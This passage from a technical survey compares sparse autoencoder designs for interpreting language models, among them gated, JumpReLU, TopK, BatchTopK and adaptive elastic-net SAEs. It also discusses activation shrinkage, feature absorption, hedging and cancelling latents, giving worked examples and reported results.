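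$$\pi_i=w_i\cdot(x-b)+b^{\text{gate}}_i,\qquad m_i=e^{r_i}\,w_i\cdot(x-b)+b^{\text{mag}}_i$$

The latent's activation is max(mᵢ, 0) if the gate πᵢ is positive, and zero otherwise. The gate and mᵢ use the same direction, so computing mᵢ adds only a scale rᵢ and an offset for each latent.

A yes-or-no gate has no slope, so training cannot adjust it through the reconstruction error alone. The loss therefore has three terms:

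$$\|x-\hat x\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_i\max(\pi_i,0)+\|x-\hat x_{\text{frozen}}(\max(\pi,0))\|_2^2$$

The first term is the usual reconstruction error, and the second is an L1 penalty on the gate signals. The third, the auxiliary loss, measures the error in reconstructing the input from the gate signals alone, using a copy of the decoder that this term cannot change. Without the auxiliary loss, the gates would close because nothing would oppose the L1 penalty.

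Suppose the effects in the four-effect example are the strengths of concepts with perpendicular directions, and λ = 1. The second and third terms together are an ordinary SAE loss, so the first three gate signals shrink by 0.5, to 4.5, 1.5 and 0.3, and the fourth gate stays closed. The magnitude path has no penalty, so it learns an offset of zero and outputs 5, 2 and 0.8. The result is hard thresholding with a cut-off of 0.5. The separate offset matters because the penalty subtracts a constant, which Wright and Sharkey's scaling factors could not fully reverse.

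Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared gated and ordinary SAEs on a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B, and Gemma-7B. A training step for a gated SAE takes up to 50% more computation, so they gave the ordinary SAEs 50% more latents. The gated SAEs still reconstructed better at a given L0, and at many places in the models they needed only half as many active latents to reconstruct equally well. The relative reconstruction bias showed that gated SAEs also have no overall shrinkage.

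More accurate magnitudes account for only a small part of this gain. Freezing an ordinary SAE's directions and training only a new scale and offset for each latent closed little of the gap. Two other variants support this conclusion. Performance fell when the auxiliary loss could also change the decoder, which exposes the decoder's directions to the penalty. Giving each path its own encoder directions did not improve performance, so shared directions seem good enough for both tasks.

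Better reconstruction does not necessarily make latents easier to understand. In a blinded study, raters judged each of 342 latents from the two larger models as interpretable, maybe interpretable or not interpretable. On a scale from 0 to 2, the gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. Rajamanoharan and colleagues conclude only that the gated latents are at least comparable in interpretability.

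The jump at the cut-off is a problem for attribution methods that average gradients between two activation vectors, as Marks and colleagues do. These methods rely on the effect changing smoothly between the two vectors. If a latent switches from 0 to 0.5 at one point, the gradients on either side don't reflect the jump.

### JumpReLU with an L0 penalty

Because the two paths share a direction, a gated encoder is equivalent to a single path with a threshold θᵢ for each latent. Values above the threshold pass through unchanged, and values below it become zero. This function is called JumpReLU. A follow-up paper from 2024 by many of the same researchers, *Jumping Ahead*, trains the thresholds directly with a penalty on the number of active latents:

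$$\|x-\hat x\|_2^2+\lambda\,\|f\|_0$$

For a single concept of strength g, leaving the latent inactive adds g² to the loss as reconstruction error, and activating it adds a penalty of λ. The loss is therefore lowest when the latent activates only for strengths above √λ. At λ = 0.25, strengths of 5, 2, 0.8 and 0.3 become 5, 2, 0.8 and 0. The gated encoder gives the same result, but it needs a second path and an auxiliary reconstruction.

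The count again lacks a usable slope, because a small change in the threshold θ leaves it unchanged unless an activation lies exactly at θ. Training therefore estimates the slope from activations in a narrow band around θ. If many activations lie in that band, raising θ slightly would switch many of them off. On Gemma 2 9B, the paper reports reconstructions at least as good as those of gated and TopK SAEs at a given L0.

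### TopK and BatchTopK

TopK removes the penalty altogether. Gao and colleagues compute

$$f=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\big)$$

and train on the reconstruction error alone. With k = 3, the four-effect example gives 5, 2, 0.8 and 0.

In a 2024 comparison of SAEs with 32,768 latents on GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that TopK reconstructed better at a given L0 than SAEs with an L1 penalty and about as well as gated ones. Its advantage over L1 grew with the number of latents, and was larger when measured by how well the language model predicted text from the reconstructions than by squared error. Simple text patterns also described TopK latents better, capturing more than 1.5 times as large a share of their activations as they did for L1 latents, with slightly more false matches. Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that TopK latents have fewer spurious weak activations.

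The main drawback is dead latents, which stop activating and then receive no training signal. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died in some tests. One countermeasure is to start each latent's encoder direction equal to its decoder direction. Another is to add a loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones have missed. With both, only 7% of the latents in the largest SAE tested were dead.

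A fixed k also allows the same number of activations on every token, however much the token contains. BatchTopK, another method from 2024, applies the limit to a whole batch instead. Suppose k = 2 and the candidate activations are 5, 2, 0.8 and 0.3 on one token and 0.4, 0.1, 0 and 0 on another. TopK keeps 5 and 2 on the first token and 0.4 and 0.1 on the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest overall, which are 5, 2, 0.8 and 0.4. If the directions are perpendicular, this reduces the squared error from 0.73 to 0.10. When the SAE is in use, a threshold learned in training replaces the comparison within the batch, so a token's activations do not depend on the other tokens in the batch.

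### Adaptive elastic-net SAEs

A recent proposal returns to L1 with different weights. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that dead latents and shrinkage have a common cause. When directions overlap strongly, a small change in the input can cause a large change in the best L1 solution, and a one-step encoder cannot follow it. They combine the adaptive lasso with a small squared penalty, which makes the best solution change more smoothly:

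$$\tfrac12\|x-\hat x\|_2^2+\lambda_1\sum_i w_i f_i+\lambda_2\sum_i f_i^2$$

The ordinary adaptive lasso needs a first fit to set its weights. Here a running average of each latent's activation takes its place. The weight is

$$w_i=\left(\frac{\bar f_{\text{ref}}}{\bar f_i}\right)^{\gamma}$$

where f̄ᵢ is latent i's running average and f̄_ref is the mean of these averages among the most active latents, the top 5% in their largest experiment. That experiment used γ = 0.5 and limited the weights to between 0.01 and 10. Training starts with equal weights, so that a latent with a poor start does not immediately get a heavy penalty and die.

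Chaudhry and colleagues prove that an idealised version eliminates the L1 shrinkage, provided that the penalty on every real feature becomes negligible while the penalty on every spurious one grows without limit. The practical formula does not guarantee this. The running average includes tokens on which a latent is inactive, so a latent can have a low average because its concept is weak or because it is rare. Suppose the reference average is 0.5 and two concepts both have a strength of 5. The first is present on 10% of tokens, so its average is 0.5 and its weight is 1. The second is present on 0.1% of tokens, so its average is 0.005 and its weight is 10. At λ₁ = 0.05, the common concept loses 0.05 and the rare one loses 0.5. Every latent outside the top 5% has a weight of at least 1, so most latents are penalised at least as heavily as they would be under a plain L1 penalty with the same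 λ₁.

The table compares this method (AEN) with TopK on Pythia-70M and Llama 3.1 8B.

| Model and approximate L0 | Variance explained, TopK | Variance explained, AEN | Dead latents, TopK | Dead latents, AEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, 16 | 68.0% | 63.2% | 2.3% | 6.6% |
| Pythia-70M, 32 | 76.0% | 71.9% | 13.9% | 1.3% |
| Pythia-70M, 128 | 90.4% | 85.4% | 12.0% | 3.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 32 | 50.5% | 19.9% | 88.0% | 55.4% |
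| Llama 3.1 8B, 128 | 65.6% | 46.9% | 80.3% | 39.3% |

AEN usually leaves fewer latents dead than the TopK SAEs do, but it always explains less of the variance, and much less on Llama. The comparison of dead latents also favours AEN because the TopK SAEs had no auxiliary loss to revive theirs.

For Pythia-70M at an L0 of 128, Chaudhry and colleagues also report that reconstructions were 0.954 times the size of the originals for TopK and 0.876 times for AEN. An unbiased SAE that explained a share R of the variance would have a ratio of about √R, which gives about 0.951 for TopK and 0.924 for AEN. By this rough calculation, TopK has no shrinkage and AEN still has about 5%. An SAE with a plain L1 penalty lost about 25%, but at an L0 of 22, so the two figures do not show how much the adaptive weights helped.

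The paper attributes the more even use of latents to a heavier penalty on the most active ones, but its formula gives those latents the lightest penalty. In artificial data with strongly overlapping directions, AEN explained more variance than TopK (66.5% against 54.7% at an L0 of 32), and both had a size ratio of almost 1. AEN therefore seems most promising where directions overlap heavily, but it does not yet give more accurate magnitudes than TopK on a language model.

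### How much L1 shrinkage remains in practice

Most researchers use SAEs that others have trained, so the encoders in public collections largely determine how common L1 shrinkage is. Google's Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, OpenAI's collection for GPT-2 small uses TopK, and Llama Scope is based on a variant of TopK. Chaudhry and colleagues describe JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK as the state of the art in efficiency. None of the three penalises the size of an activation.

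L1 shrinkage in SAEs is therefore mainly a problem in older dictionaries and in studies that still train with L1. These include the Pythia-70M SAEs used in *Sparse Feature Circuits* and the L1 crosscoders that Minder and colleagues tested. The tanh penalty used in attribution graphs is an intermediate case, since it shrinks mostly weak latents. Readers of an SAE-based explanation can usually tell whether shrinkage is a concern by looking up the training loss. Lasso surrogates such as ContextCite still use an L1 penalty, which shrinks their coefficients.

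### Feature absorption

An SAE without shrinkage can still assign a concept's magnitude to the wrong latent. *A Is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) describes how this happens when one concept implies another. For example, every occurrence of the word "short" is also a word that starts with S. Suppose both concepts have a strength of 1 and perpendicular directions, a for "starts with S" and b for "short".

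An accurate SAE activates two latents on "short", each at 1. An SAE can also give the "short" latent the direction (a + b)/√2 and leave the "starts with S" latent inactive on this word. The "short" latent then activates at 1.41, and the reconstruction is still perfect. The encoder can easily keep the "starts with S" latent inactive on "short" by using the direction a − b for it, which gives 1 on "sample" and 0 on "short".

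The second solution scores better under every sparsity rule. It lowers the L1 norm from 2 to 1.41 and the number of active latents from 2 to 1, which also frees a place for another latent under TopK. The pressure for sparsity itself causes absorption, so replacing L1 with L0 does not prevent it. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in SAEs trained on language models by checking latents that seemed to detect a word's first letter. These latents failed to activate on particular words, for which a more specific latent carried the first-letter information instead. Changing the SAE's size or sparsity was not enough to solve the problem.

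The usual checks for shrinkage don't detect this error. The reconstruction has the right length, so the relative reconstruction bias is 1. Refitting the active latents changes nothing, because the reconstruction error is already zero. Yet an explanation would give "starts with S" a magnitude of 0 on a word that starts with S.

### Feature hedging

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin et al., 2025) describes hedging, which occurs when an SAE has fewer latents than there are concepts. It is the same error as the omitted-feature effect in LIME and in refitted regressions, except that it changes a latent's direction as well as its magnitude.

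Suppose an SAE has a latent for concept A but none for concept B. Both concepts have a strength of 1, and their directions, a and b, are perpendicular. B is present on 50% of the inputs with A and on 10% of the inputs without it. If the latent is active exactly when A is present, the direction that minimises the squared error is the difference between the average inputs with and without A, which is a + 0.4b. Rescaling this direction to length one makes the latent's activation 1.08 instead of 1, and the direction is about 22 degrees away from a. If B were less common with A than without it, the direction would contain a negative amount of b.

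Hedging is caused by the reconstruction loss, so even an SAE with no sparsity rule would hedge. Adding latents helps if they represent the missing concepts, but this can conflict with remedies for absorption. Matryoshka SAEs, for example, train a series of nested dictionaries so that the smallest has to learn general concepts by itself. That discourages specific latents from absorbing those concepts, but a small dictionary leaves out more concepts, so it hedges more.

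### A wrongly set number of active latents

TopK requires choosing k instead of λ, and a wrong k can also produce latents that mix concepts. Suppose concepts A and B often occur together, and an SAE has two latents but can activate only one per input (k = 1). If each concept has its own latent, the SAE misses one concept whenever both are present, for a squared error of 1. If instead one latent represents A and the other represents the mixture (a + b)/√2, the error is zero when both are present or A is alone, and 0.5 when B is alone. The mixture gives a lower average error if A and B occur together more than half as often as B occurs alone. When both are present, only the mixture latent is active, at 1.41. With k = 2, separate latents for A and B would have no error.

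In *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso find that an SAE mixes correlated concepts to improve its reconstructions when its L0 is too low. When the L0 is too high, other mixed solutions reconstruct the input as well as the correct one. Bal's toy model, where a larger k recovered far fewer features, is an extreme example of an L0 that is too high. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most commonly used SAEs have an L0 that is too low. If so, the pressure to keep explanations short distorts the magnitudes even when the training loss does not penalize their size.

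### Latents that cancel each other

Without a penalty on size, activations can also become much too large. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found this in models where one direction dominates the activation vectors. Language models produce extremely large values in a few entries on a few tokens, often the first token of a text. As a result, 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers studied lies along that direction, the first principal component.

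One latent could represent this direction exactly, but so could two latents whose directions lean away from it on opposite sides. Suppose the signal has a size of 10 and the two latents each point 60 degrees away from it. At an activation of 10, each latent contributes 5 along the signal's direction and 8.7 sideways, and the sideways parts cancel. The reconstruction is perfect, but the explanation lists two latents at 10 each for a signal of 10. If a researcher deletes one of them, the other's sideways part is no longer cancelled, and the language model receives a sideways signal of 8.7 that was not in the original.

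TopK does not favor any of these solutions over the others, as long as the latents fit within k. There are infinitely many such solutions, because the sideways direction can be any direction perpendicular to the main one. An L1 penalty does distinguish them, since the activations add up to 20 in one case and 10 in the other. Delisle and Tan prove that for latents with unit-length directions, the total activation is lowest when every active latent points exactly along the signal.

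Their TopK SAEs did split the dominant direction. Each of the ten models had between 38 and 106 latents partly aligned with it, about 1% of those in use. These latents rarely matched between training runs that differed only in their random starting point. They also dominated the 50 latents whose deletion most harmed the language model's predictions. In five models, only 5% to 11% of these top 50 had a counterpart in another run with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, compared with 47% to 63% of all latents. In four models, deleting only the sideways parts of the top 50 caused 88% to 100% of the average damage from deleting them completely, which supports the cancellation explanation.

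The choice of encoder makes a large difference. The table gives the share of the top 50 latents that recur in another run.

| Model (variance along the main direction) | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Gated | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B (99.9%) | 6% | 33% | 32% | 47% | 97% |
| GPT-2 (97.0%) | 5.5% | 17.5% | 11.5% | 11% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (96.9%) | 56% | 62% | 61% | 99% | 97% |
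| Pythia-1.4B (96.4%) | 10% | 14% | 12% | 86% | 98.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B (70.0%) | 90% | 90% | 75% | 63% | 95% |

The L1 penalty gives stable results everywhere, while the encoders that avoid shrinkage mostly give unstable results when one direction dominates. But this measure of stability compares only directions, so two L1 SAEs can agree perfectly on their latents and still underestimate every activation by the same amount.

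### Adding a small L1 term to TopK

Delisle and Tan then added a penalty of β times the sum of the activations to the TopK loss. The table below gives their results on GPT-2, with five training runs for each value of β. The last column counts latents partly aligned with the dominant direction.

| β | Top 50 shared | Active latents | Variance unexplained outside the main direction | Partly aligned latents |
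|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 64.00 | 13.94% | 65 |
| 0.03 | 14.8% | 63.97 | 13.89% | 97 |
| 0.1 | 52.1% | 63.80 | 13.87% | 461 |
| 0.3 | 94.9% | 63.47 | 13.87% | 1,307 |

The top latents became almost fully reproducible with no loss of sparsity or reconstruction quality. On Pythia-1.4B, a β of 0.1 raised the shared portion from 10% to 94%. Much larger values of β made the results worse. At β = 10, only about eight latents remained active, and more than half of the variance outside the main direction was unexplained.

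In gated SAEs, the penalty needs to act on the magnitude path's scales and offsets. On GPT-2, a penalty of 0.1 that could change only these parameters raised the shared portion of the top 50 from 11% to 89%. When the same penalty could act only through the shared encoder directions, the shared portion of the top 50 was 10%. The gated design prevents shrinkage by leaving the magnitude path without a penalty, but this also allows that path to learn large activations that cancel.

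The added penalty left directions split across partly aligned latents instead of producing the simple solution of one latent per direction. The number of these latents rose twentyfold, though their share of the top 50 fell from 94% to 73%. The penalty did make the split more reproducible, since different runs now learned similar partly aligned latents.

The method can also fail outright. In a separate set of ten GPT-2 runs that limited the size of the gradient at each training step, β = 0.3 left a median of 0.05 active latents, and the SAE explained none of the variance outside the main direction. The scale of the loss can have an effect this large. With β = 0.3, the penalty lowers an isolated activation by 0.15 if the squared error is summed over GPT-2's 768 entries, but by about 115 if it is averaged over them.

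With the sum, shrinkage would be modest for most latents. The reconstruction errors for GPT-2 imply that a typical active latent contributes about 7 to the length of the vector, so a loss of 0.15 would be about 2%. The stable reconstruction error in the table is weak evidence that shrinkage is small, because lowering 64 perpendicular latents by 0.15 each would add only 1.4 to a squared error of about 570, even though a latent with a true activation of 0.5 would lose 30%. Refitting the activations with and without the added term would measure the shrinkage directly.

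### Removing the dominant direction instead

Delisle and Tan remedy the instability without penalising magnitudes. They subtract the dominant direction before training, have the SAE reconstruct the rest, and add the direction back afterwards. In the models whose most important latents had been less reproducible than average, this raised the shared portion of the top 50 latents from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. It also reduced the error outside the dominant direction in every model they tested. Qwen-2.5-7B improved most, with a reduction of 33.9%, while the reductions for the other models ranged from 0.8% to 4.9%. On tokens with extremely large values, an ordinary TopK SAE used about 63 of its 64 active latents on the dominant direction.

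For an existing SAE, they suggest leaving the partly aligned latents out of the ranking, which requires no retraining and gave a shared portion of 77.5% to 96%. The problem also depends on the measure of importance. When they replaced a latent's activation with another of its nonzero values instead of deleting it, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 latents recurred even without a correction, but only 27.5% of Pythia-1.4B's did.

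A dominant direction also makes tests for shrinkage less sensitive. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explain 99.96% of the total variance but leave 33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained. If an SAE reproduced that direction exactly and shrank everything else by 20%, its relative reconstruction bias would still be 0.9998. The effect varies across published collections. In Gemma Scope 2, the share of unexplained variance is about twice as high outside the main direction as overall. In Qwen Scope, it is almost 100 times as high if one includes the extreme tokens that its developers removed for training. In Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 collection, the two shares differ by at most about 5%. OpenAI's SAEs rescale every token's vector to the same length, and without that step the ratio between the two shares would be 10.9 instead of 1.03 for one of them.
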